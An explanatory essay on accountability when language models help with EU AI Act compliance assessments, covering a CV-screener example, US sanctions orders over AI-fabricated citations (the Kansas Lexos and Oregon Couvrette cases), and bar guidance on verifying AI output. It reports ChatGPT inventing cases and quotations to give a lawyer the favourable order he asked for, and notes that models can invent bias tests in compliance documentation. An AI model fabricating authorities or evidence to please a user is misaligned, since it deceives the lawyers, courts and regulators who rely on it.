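# Professional accountability when language models help assess whether AI systems comply

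## Who answers for an assessment of an AI system, and where a language model enters

A compliance assessment is a judgement, supported by reasons and evidence, on whether an AI system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Companies assess their own products, and consultants, auditors, lawyers and regulators assess other people's. Some now hand part of the work to a language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to instructions, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Language models make mistakes, and a mistake in an assessment can let an unlawful or unsafe product onto the market. Professional accountability concerns who must explain the error to a court or an authority, and who pays for it.

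Assessing an AI system with the help of a language model involves two AI systems. The assessed system is the one whose compliance or safety is in question. The assessing model is the language model that somebody uses to draft or make the judgement. The assessed system may itself be a language model, but the example here is simpler. It is software that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and gives the employer a ranked shortlist. A company sells it in the European Union, where the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets out what must happen before the sale.

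### From a product description to a signed declaration

Under the Act, the company is the provider, meaning the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider is responsible for nearly everything up to the sale. The employer who buys the software is a deployer and has fewer duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

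The provider begins by describing what the software does and what it is for. The stated purpose matters because the EU AI Act attaches most of its duties to uses. The Act bans some practices, permits high-risk systems under strict conditions, requires transparency from a third class (people should know when they are talking to a machine), and places few requirements on the rest. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each class: software that reads employees' emotions at work, a CV screener, an online shop's chatbot and an email spam filter. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on, have separate rules.

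Risk classification means deciding which class a system falls into, and for the CV screener this is not hard. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its employment entry covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In the European Commission's *Employment* examples, a ranking tool is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database can be exempt, under an exemption that the provider declares for itself. The provider is responsible for the classification, and no authority approves it beforehand. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help with harder cases.

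High-risk systems have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider uses the technical documentation to demonstrate that its system meets them. For the CV screener, this would describe the data behind the scoring, the tests for unequal treatment of women or of applicants with disabilities, the error rates, and the controls that let a recruiter set a score aside. The provider may pay a consultant to write the documentation, but still answers for it.

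Assessors may also read source code or transcripts of staff interviews, but they regard this documentation as the most important factor in their judgement, according to *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models as compliance assessors. The researchers found little or no public documentation of real systems, perhaps because companies treat it as confidential. Outsiders can therefore rarely check whether a given system's documentation is accurate.

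The next step is the compliance assessment, which the Act calls a conformity assessment. The provider either assesses its own system, which is called internal control, or has a notified body examine its quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an outside organisation designated by a national authority. *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition of the Act prescribes internal control for CV screening, as for every Annex III use other than biometrics.

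Under internal control, the provider that built the CV screener also decides whether it complies. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists three steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes.

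The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) or, where available, common specifications that the Commission lays down instead. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. AI inside products that have their own safety law, such as medical devices, follows that law's procedure. The Commission can extend outside assessment to CV screeners and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, whichever route applies.

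If the CV screener passes, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity stating that the system meets the requirements, and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration (*Article 47*, European Commission's edition). The declaration must also include a statement that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", and the name, function and signature of the person who signs it (Annex V, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

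That person signs on the company's behalf, and the Act's fines fall on the company. Bauer Group's *Template* for such a declaration gives the maximum fines as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for non-compliance, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The declaration need not name a consultant, even one who wrote the whole assessment.

### When the duties apply

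None of this binds the provider of a CV screener yet. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including CV screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety law. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the date was moved because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Many papers still give the old date. Tao and colleagues, for instance, give it for most of the obligations then remaining.

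The postponement covers only the parts of the Act on classification, requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and the declaration of conformity are in other parts and keep their old date. This is why artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* shows 2 August 2026 at the top, while the same site's *Article 16*, which lists the provider's duties, shows the new dates. The discrepancy probably matters little, since a provider can hardly declare conformity with requirements that do not yet apply.

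A CV screener that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A provider that writes an assessment in 2026 is therefore preparing for these duties or responding to a customer's request.

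### Where a language model can enter

The main attraction of using a language model is lower cost. Marino and colleagues collect estimates that an assessment can take up to two and a half days, cost €7,500 per system and account for as much as 17% of an AI project's expense. These estimates date from 2021, three years before the Act became law, and should be treated as rough. Even so, a small firm with no lawyer on staff has an obvious reason to try a model.

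A language model could enter the assessment at the very start, with the risk classification. In one project that Marino and colleagues describe, Davvetas and colleagues built a tool that takes an AI system's type and intended use, looks up relevant passages of the Act and returns a risk level. An error here is hard to recover from. If the model classifies a CV screener as minimal-risk, nobody writes the documentation that might have exposed the mistake.

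Language models can also help people draft the documentation, as Sovrano and colleagues have one do. The risk is that a model can write a convincing paragraph about a bias test, complete with sample sizes, even if no engineer ran one. Invented content presented as real is called a hallucination.

The model can also make the judgement itself. Makovec and colleagues gave GPT-4 a project's files, such as datasets and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), along with access to the relevant parts of the Act, and had it predict how far the system complied. Alternatively, a human assessor can reach the conclusion and use the model only to write the report. The model then still supplies the stated reasons, the references to articles and the quotations, which are much of what a reader will rely on. Somebody can also have a model check the finished report for gaps and contradictions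 before anyone signs it.

A provider is free to use models at several of these points, and their errors can then compound. Suppose one model drafts the CV screener's documentation and another judges compliance by reading it. The second model compares the text with the Act but has no access to the software, so it cannot distinguish an invented bias test from a real one. To verify a model's statement, someone has to check it against a source that does not depend on the model, which here would be the test logs, the training data or the scores the software actually gives. Under internal control, there is no outside body to request them.

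### Four things accountability can mean

People use the word for several duties, and the same person does not always bear all of them.

The most familiar form of accountability is answering for what one signs. A signatory is answerable for a document, whoever or whatever drafted it. In American courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. The declaration of conformity works in a similar way, although the signature commits the company. In both settings, the signature carries no less weight if a model wrote the text.

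Supervisors also answer for how the work was done. A senior professional must take reasonable steps to ensure that other people's work, including work done with tools, meets professional standards. A partner in a law or audit firm can fail in this duty without having signed anything. The AI Act similarly requires a provider's quality management system to set out the responsibilities of management and staff. A company that uses a model for assessment is also a deployer of that model, so it must support its staff's AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus weakened that duty, and companies do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

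An assessor may also have to answer for their independence, meaning the absence of ties to the assessed party that could bias their judgement. Even an accurate report can be worthless to a customer who learns that its author had a stake in the result. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess. So must an auditor who gives an attestation, a formal opinion by an independent professional that another party's claims are fairly stated. Internal control involves no promise of independence, but this weakness is at least visible because everyone knows that the provider assessed its own system.

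An applicant whom the CV screener wrongly ranked at the bottom has lost a chance of a job. Any claim for that harm would rest on discrimination law or other national law, and would probably be against the employer. The employer might then pursue the provider, and the provider might pursue the consultant. Who finally bears the loss depends heavily on the contracts between them.

A language model can bear none of these duties under present law. The Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that markets a system under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and a model is none of these. AI systems lack legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, make contracts and be sued. A model can generate a name at the foot of a declaration, but that does not commit anyone. It has no licence for a professional body to withdraw,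 so a duty to supervise cannot be enforced against it. The people who offer an opinion are the ones who promise independence, whether or not the firm that trained the model has an interest in the outcome. A model also has no assets with which to compensate the rejected applicant, and no turnover on which to base a 3% fine.

Lawmakers could change this. Companies have no minds either, but the law treats them as persons because that is useful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, though no EU law has created one. Such a status would do little for the rejected applicant unless somebody also provided money to pay compensation.

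## Sanctions for signing: the Kansas patent brief and other court orders

A language model cannot be held responsible for a document, so American judges have held the signers responsible in hundreds of decisions since 2023. In nearly all of them, someone asked a model for case law, the model produced false citations or quotations, and a lawyer filed them unchecked. These decisions concern court briefs, which differ from compliance assessments and have different readers, but they are probably the largest body of rulings on what a signature means when a model drafted the document.

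### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers in civil cases before the US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs, files or later argues from such a paper certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law", or by a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. The lawyer is certifying their own belief, which must rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer can comply with the rule and still lose the argument.

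Judge Julie Robinson set out how courts apply this in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Courts ask whether a reasonable, competent lawyer would have made the filing, so sincerity is no defence. The amount of checking required varies with the circumstances, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024) a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

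A lawyer also cannot delegate this duty, as the Supreme Court held in 1989. A partner may leave the research to an associate, but by signing the brief, the partner still promises to have personally made a reasonable inquiry. If each signatory could rely on the others, five lawyers could sign a brief that none of them had checked.

Courts have not needed to amend the rule for language models. In an order reported by Law & Crime, an Oregon appeals court compared a lawyer who takes a first draft from a colleague with one who "overly relies on a computer". The judges wrote that in both cases, the lawyer who signs the final brief certifies that the citations are accurate.

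*Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023, made the problem famous. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented and, after the court asked questions, submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to the case's entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. Judge Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

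### Five signatures in Kansas

The Kansas order, dated 2 February 2026, is more useful than *Mata* on accountability because five lawyers had put their names to the same work and each gave a different excuse. Their client, Lexos, owned patents on changing the look of a cursor on a web page and accused the retailer Overstock of infringing them. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Overstock asked the court to exclude his opinion and argued that Lexos could not prove infringement without it. The Lexos team needed decisions in which a court had forgiven an expert for that kind of mistake.

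Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years in practice, queried ChatGPT twice. In the second query he told it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, "with caselaw support". It gave him the favourable answer he had requested. Robinson lists eleven misstatements of authority in the resulting brief, some of which Seth repeated in a second brief filed the same day.

Only one case on her list, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, is a complete invention. Its case number belongs to a Social Security appeal over which Robinson herself had presided. Most of the other errors involve real decisions with made-up quotations or the wrong holding, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught them. Lexos cited *Liquid Dynamics*, for instance, to show that an expert may testify despite using a partly wrong definition, but the appeals court in that case upheld the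 exclusion of expert evidence that rested on a wrong definition.

Nobody checked anything. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and set them out in a table with their reply. Eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected brief, and Robinson eventually ordered everyone on the signature blocks to explain themselves under penalty of perjury. They did so in five sworn declarations, filed in January as a *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). Robinson found all five in breach of Rule 11 and admonished them publicly, but the further sanctions varied:

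| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Sanction beyond the admonishment |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT and did not verify its output | $5,000; loss of admission to this court; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and certify new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead counsel and head of his firm | Read neither | $3,000; must certify new checking procedures |
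| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at Joe's firm | Read neither; on holiday abroad at the time of filing | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, checked no citations, filed them | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, associate at Joe's firm | Drafted other passages and made small edits to Seth's work | None |

Seth had the most sympathetic explanation. His mother and aunt were both in hospital at the time and died within weeks. He said that he had never used ChatGPT before, had meant to check the citations, and had written about 95% of the brief himself. He also asked Robinson not to punish anyone else. She accepted that he had not meant to deceive her, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or for a colleague's help. His claim to have written most of the brief did not help him, because apart from generic references to the standard for expert evidence,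 every citation in it came from ChatGPT and was defective.

Seth also promised never again to take case law from AI. Robinson found this insufficient because a ban would address neither of Seth's failings. The breach was using a tool without understanding it and then failing to check the results, rather than using AI itself.

Joe and Kula relied on a ban of exactly this kind. Their firm prohibited AI in court filings, and they had no reason to think that Seth, who worked elsewhere, was using it. Robinson answered that they had signed documents they had not read. They could have avoided the whole risk by leaving their names off. Joe gave no information about how the firm enforced its policy, which in any case did not bind outside co-counsel. Neither man acknowledged a breach. (Bar rules on supervising other people's work, which raise a separate question, also apply to managers like Joe.)

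Cooper said in his defense that nothing in the drafts looked suspicious. He evidently did look, since he had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier filing. But a convincing hallucinated citation is complete, so looking for missing details would not catch it. His signature mattered more than most because the out-of-state lawyers could not file directly and needed a Kansas lawyer to vouch for them. Robinson still fined him less than the two who had read nothing. Cooper admitted that he had a duty to check, described his firm's new verification policy, and had voluntarily stopped sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year.

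Doell was in the hardest position, because his superiors had asked him to tidy up a much more senior lawyer's draft and nobody expected him to question its case law. Robinson called that position "untenable" but still found him in breach, and imposed no sanction on him beyond the admonishment.

Some of the five might have avoided sanctions altogether in another part of the country. All of them stressed that they had not acted in bad faith, but Robinson treated that as irrelevant to whether they had broken the rule. She noted that other appeals courts disagree when the judge, rather than the opponent, starts the proceedings. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith if the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the paper, and the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, ordinarily reserves such sanctions for conduct close to contempt of court. Joe and Kula were careless, but it would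 be hard to call them dishonest on these facts.

Lexos also faced consequences. Robinson refused to let it replace the false authorities with real ones, so its corrected brief kept only three of the case citations. Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc* records that Overstock won the lawsuit in March 2026 because Lexos's theory of infringement did not fit the court's reading of the patents. Better research might therefore not have changed the outcome.

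### Oregon: a larger bill, and a lawyer who signed nothing

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* grew out of a family dispute over a winery. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called it "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. *Oregon AI Sanction*, from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, goes through his two orders page by page. Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. Some reports give a single larger number, presumably the two added together, such as the "more than 20 fake citations and quotes" in Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).

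Clarke set the fine at $15,500, using rates from Oregon's state appeals court of $500 for each false case and $1,000 for each false quotation. He added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees because he feared that lawyers would otherwise treat the fines as a cost of doing business. He also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

The Oregon sanctions totaled about $110,000, compared with $12,000 in fines in Kansas, but apart from fees the two courts imposed similar sums. Robinson could not award fees in Kansas because Rule 11 does not allow it when a judge acts without a motion from the other side. In Oregon, the defendants had filed one. The more important difference between the two cases is the dismissal in Oregon.

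In the Oregon case, Clarke found that the client, Joanne Couvrette, had likely drafted the briefs with AI. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, has said that he never used it, but he owes $95,998.72 because he was responsible for what he presented to the court. Rule 11 protects a client who has a lawyer from having to pay for bad legal arguments, although Couvrette lost her claims. She and her co-plaintiffs have appealed against later rulings in the case. Brigandi had not paid the fine by 12 June 2026.

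Timothy Murphy, the Oregon local counsel, owes the remaining $14,205.66, although he did not sign the briefs. Clarke ruled against him because a local court rule requires local counsel to participate meaningfully in the case, and Murphy had left everything to Brigandi. *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K* (Keckley, 2026) reported that Murphy had failed to catch the false citations, but the ruling was narrower. According to Vaquill, Clarke added that the rule does not ordinarily oblige local counsel to verify a colleague's citations. Refusing to sign therefore protects a lawyer from Rule 11 but not from other duties, such as the duty to participate. Murphy owes about fourteen times the $1,000 that Cooper paid in Kansas for signing without checking.

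Using specialised legal software has not excused lawyers either. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that even tools from trusted legal suppliers carry a risk of error, and that a lawyer cannot leave the supervision of AI work to "staff".

### What the case counts measure

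Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the database that most people quote. It listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, which took the figure from the site, 2,184 on 10 October. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026), by Pamela Langham of the Maryland State Bar Association, gives yearly American totals taken from the database on 27 July: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 so far in 2026.

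People representing themselves accounted for 405 of the 668 cases and lawyers for 256; the rest included a few judges and expert witnesses. Counting only lawyers can make the problem look much smaller. When the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states, cited the database in February 2026, it gave a figure of 239 cases by American lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) checked the spreadsheet because that number seemed so low, and found it was right.

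Not every entry records a sanction. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Some cases ended with a warning. Vaquill counted 587 entries involving American lawyers in the October spreadsheet, of which 158 listed a dollar amount. The median amount was $3,000.

The totals show that a great many people have kept making a mistake that was front-page news in 2023. Langham reads them as a "rapid acceleration of errors", but they cannot show that models or lawyers have become less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI and so nobody can calculate an error rate. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many mistakes, the database would still grow fivefold. The count of errors is uncertain too. It leaves out every false citation that no one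 noticed or that a judge chose not to mention, and it rises as people get better at finding them. Charlotin himself now offers an automated checker.

The entries also provide little evidence about which model is worst. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) analysed American lawyers' cases up to October 2025 and found that most did not specify the tool. Half of those that did involved some version of ChatGPT, as one would expect of the most popular chatbot even if its error rate were average.

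Measuring how often models hallucinate citations requires an experiment, such as the one described in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations in legal databases. The models improved markedly after GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not continue, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. That figure applies to the free tools of late 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

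Even so, it shows how a low error rate per citation adds up across a brief. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being false, a brief with 20 citations has about a 26% chance (0.9343^20) of containing no false ones. Real errors probably cluster, so more briefs would be clean and the rest would contain more false citations. In either case, a lawyer who spot-checks two citations and finds them sound has learned very little about the others.

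### Missing an opponent's false citations

Some judges have begun to ask why opposing lawyers didn't notice faulty citations. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight faulty authorities in a motion by IBSpot.com. The court started drafting an order to show cause, then held it back to see whether the opposing lawyers would also use false citations. They did not, but they flagged only one nonexistent quotation.

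In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. It declined to award legal fees to the other side because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court to the fake quotations.

There is a good objection to this. A lawyer's Rule 11 certificate covers only the papers that lawyer presents, not an adversary's. The innocent client would pay to have the other side's work checked and might have no way to recover the money. This would be particularly harsh on people who cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database.

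However, a lawyer who answers a brief should read its main cases anyway. Withholding a fee award is also much milder than a fine, and seems defensible where the lawyers would otherwise be paid for research they did not do. A fine for failing to notice would be hard to justify under the current Rule 11.

Opponents are most likely to find these errors, since they have the motive and the expertise. Overstock's lawyers found them in Kansas, and the defendants found the first ones in Oregon. Judges can be slower. Robinson learned of the problem several months after Overstock reported it, because nothing in the docket text drew her attention to it. The maker of a CV screener who assesses its own product under the EU AI Act has no opponent to check its work, so the same mistake could go unnoticed in its files for years.

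### What makes a sanction heavier or lighter

A lawyer's response after an error is discovered often matters more than the error itself. In *Green Building Initiative, Inc. v. Peacock*, in Oregon's federal court, a firm had cited two cases that AI had invented. The firm promptly admitted this, and Judge Michael Simon imposed no sanction. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, reports that the firm's voluntary remedies satisfied the court. The firm and its client gave up the related legal fees and promised to help educate other lawyers, according to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025).

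In *Couvrette*, the defendants identified two false cases on 4 April 2025. The plaintiffs' next brief, four weeks later, contained six more. The plaintiffs eventually filed amended versions, which removed the false citations but kept the statements of law they had supported, now without any authority. One invented quotation stayed in the text with only its quotation marks removed. Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". The volume of errors would have cost Brigandi money regardless, but the repetition and the sham correction made the case much worse.

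Two federal appeals courts have treated a lawyer's lack of candour as a reason for a heavier sanction. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 for a brief whose quotations and assertions had no support in the cases. The court wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction had she accepted responsibility. That June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, largely because they had repeatedly failed to be candid. Replacing a false case with a real one was not enough without an explanation of where the false one came from. Vaquill quotes the court's advice that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI".

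Blaming a subordinate is worse still. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, told a judge in 2023 that a legal intern was responsible for his false citations, and later admitted he had used ChatGPT. The state's disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, of which Crabill had to serve 90 days.

Ignorance of the technology has become a less persuasive excuse with each year of news coverage. Robinson counted that excuse against Seth. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a case with dozens of inaccurate citations, in which a federal court in Tacoma rejected the same excuse in July 2026. Two expert reports that the lawyer submitted in that case contained similar errors. Other courts have excluded such evidence.

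A lawyer's candour does not alone determine the sanction. In 2025, a judge in Wyoming praised the honesty of a lawyer who had cited eight nonexistent cases, but still fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, filed an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and was not candid about it. The judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) considered serious sanctions appropriate, but only reprimanded Renfer publicly because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

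Judges also disagree about when to impose sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer had made sloppy errors with authorities. Judge Hamilton wanted sanctions like those the same court had imposed for hallucinated citations. His colleagues outvoted him, and the court only criticized the lawyer.

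## Bar guidance on supervising AI output, and its use in Hill v. Workday

Rule 11 applies to papers that a lawyer presents to a court. Rules of professional conduct, which lawyers must follow to keep their licences, apply to most of their other work, including advice that never goes to a court. They also apply to a partner who fails to supervise an associate, even if the partner signed nothing. These rules are more relevant than Rule 11 to a lawyer who assesses an AI system, because most compliance assessments stay in a company's files.

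Each American state sets its own rules for lawyers, usually by adapting the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body. The ABA's ethics committee publishes opinions on how the Model Rules apply to new problems. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state bars build on it. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a formal opinion from 2026, cites it in stating that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

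### An "appropriate degree" of verification

The ABA committee began with competence, which Model Rule 1.1 requires. Lawyers must reasonably understand what their particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts in AI. A lawyer who relies on a model's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may violate Rule 1.1.

The committee did not define that degree, but wrote that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Less may be enough if the tool was built for legal work or the task is narrow, such as generating ideas, particularly where the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives good reason to trust it. In the committee's fullest example, a lawyer has a model summarise many long contracts. The lawyer need not read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts in full and found the summaries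 accurate.

This is sensible, since a tool that saved no reading would be useless. But the committee did not say how large the smaller set should be, and a small test can miss a tool's errors. A tool that gets one contract in twenty wrong has about a 21% chance of summarising 30 test contracts without an error (0.95^30). If the lawyer then relies on it for 500 more, about 25 of those summaries will be wrong. The supplier may also change the underlying model after the test.

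The committee was stricter about court filings. Model Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. The committee concluded that lawyers must review the model's analysis and citations before filing anything and correct the errors, including any failure to mention controlling authority. Looking up every case in the draft will not reveal a case the model left out.

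Even if a model has been thoroughly tested, a lawyer may not rely on it alone for work that requires professional judgement. The committee's examples include advising clients and negotiating their claims. A lawyer may still base advice on a model's analysis.

### Is the model an assistant?

Model Rule 5.1, on supervising other lawyers, requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that everyone in the firm follows the rules. Direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers they supervise follow them. Supervisors are responsible for another lawyer's violation only if they ordered or ratified it, or knew of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Failing to supervise is a separate breach that doesn't require knowledge of the violation.

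Model Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for overseeing nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. The ABA committee applied both rules to AI. It told managers to adopt clear policies on AI use, and it told supervisors to make sure that lawyers and staff are trained on the tools they use.

Most of what the committee wrote about supervision concerns the people who use AI tools. It also drew on earlier opinions about outsourcing, which tell lawyers to check a contractor's credentials, security and confidentiality terms, and applied those ideas to AI providers and their tools. This is advice on vetting a supplier, and it doesn't treat the model itself as a nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3, though people often cite the rule that way. Florida's bar had gone a little further in January 2024. It acknowledged that its rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but found many of the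 standards for assistants useful as guidance on AI.

Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts, so a lawyer who chose, trained and monitored a paralegal with care may have a defence when the paralegal makes a mistake. If the model is a tool rather than an assistant, its draft is the lawyer's own work, and the question is whether the lawyer checked it competently. Treating the model as a tool seems better, because a paralegal who gets forty citations right has probably looked them up and can explain how, while a model can produce forty correct citations and then invent the next one with nothing in the text to mark the change.

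### Telling the client

The ABA committee did not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI. Under Model Rule 1.4, on communication, lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks, and must follow any disclosure terms in the client's contract. They must raise the subject themselves if AI affects the basis of the fee, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. The committee reasoned that someone paying for legal advice would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to a model.

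Many tools learn from what users type into them and could reveal one client's information to somebody else. The duty of confidentiality therefore requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before putting case information into such a tool. A standard clause in the engagement letter does not count as consent.

### What has changed since, and where the rules disagree

The ABA has since closed its task force on AI and handed the work to its Center for Innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026). State bars and courts have made most of the later changes, and they disagree on how much AI output a lawyer must check.

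California has gone back and forth on this. In August 2025 its Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider moving its informal AI guidance into the professional rules. The first draft, which a committee approved in March 2026, would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output they used in representing a client. LawNext covered it under the headline *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Read literally, the draft would rule out the approach in the ABA's contract example.

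After public comments, the committee narrowed the duty. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June draft, requires professional judgement about every aspect of using AI, including inputs and outputs, but requires verification only of legal authorities. Lawyers must confirm that an authority exists and that they have described it accurately, whether they cite it to a court, a client or anyone else. Because this includes clients, it would cover the citations in a private memo on the EU AI Act.

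California's proposed AI amendments are not in force. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment again, until 12 January 2027. The new text would go in the comments to the rules, which in California help to interpret a rule but are not themselves a ground for discipline.

Colorado's bar association has also proposed a sliding scale. Its AI task force, whose report appears in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting of the court's ethics rules committee, would have lawyers take more care when the information is more sensitive or the system is allowed to do more without asking. A drafting aid would need less care than software that can open client files and send emails. The task force also advised lawyers to check the specific product's safeguards rather than assume that a well-known supplier is good enough.

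That concern about autonomy has grown since 2024, when the ABA committee was mostly considering tools that answer a prompt. California's Supreme Court had asked specifically about agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* noted that the draft rules never used the term. The State Bar instead addressed the subject in its revised, non-binding *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Internet For Lawyers' summary, the guidance bars lawyers from delegating legal judgement even to an autonomous system and requires them to review its filings manually.

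In Formal Opinion 2026-208, the Oregon State Bar allows firms to let AI agents interview prospective clients under certain conditions, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The conditions include understanding how the tool works and protecting confidential information.

Courts also disagree on whether a lawyer must disclose the use of AI to the judge. New York's Part 161, a rule in force since 1 June 2026, permits AI in court papers and does not require disclosure. An accompanying model rule would require lawyers to "carefully review" their papers and independently ensure that they contain no fabricated material. Each judge may adopt the model rule, write a different one or add nothing, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), by the appellate lawyer Cynthia Feathers. The Fifth Circuit considered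 requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but did not adopt the requirement.

The main argument for disclosing AI use is that it shows a busy judge where to look. Opponents argue that lawyers already vouch for everything they file, so a notice adds no duty. They also argue that AI is now part of ordinary research software, so nearly every brief would carry a notice. Keeping records may be more useful. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's standing order requires lawyers who use AI to keep enough records, such as their prompts, to prove they followed his rules. One of his cases shows how hard it can be to trace an error afterwards.

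### Hill v. Workday: the junior lawyer

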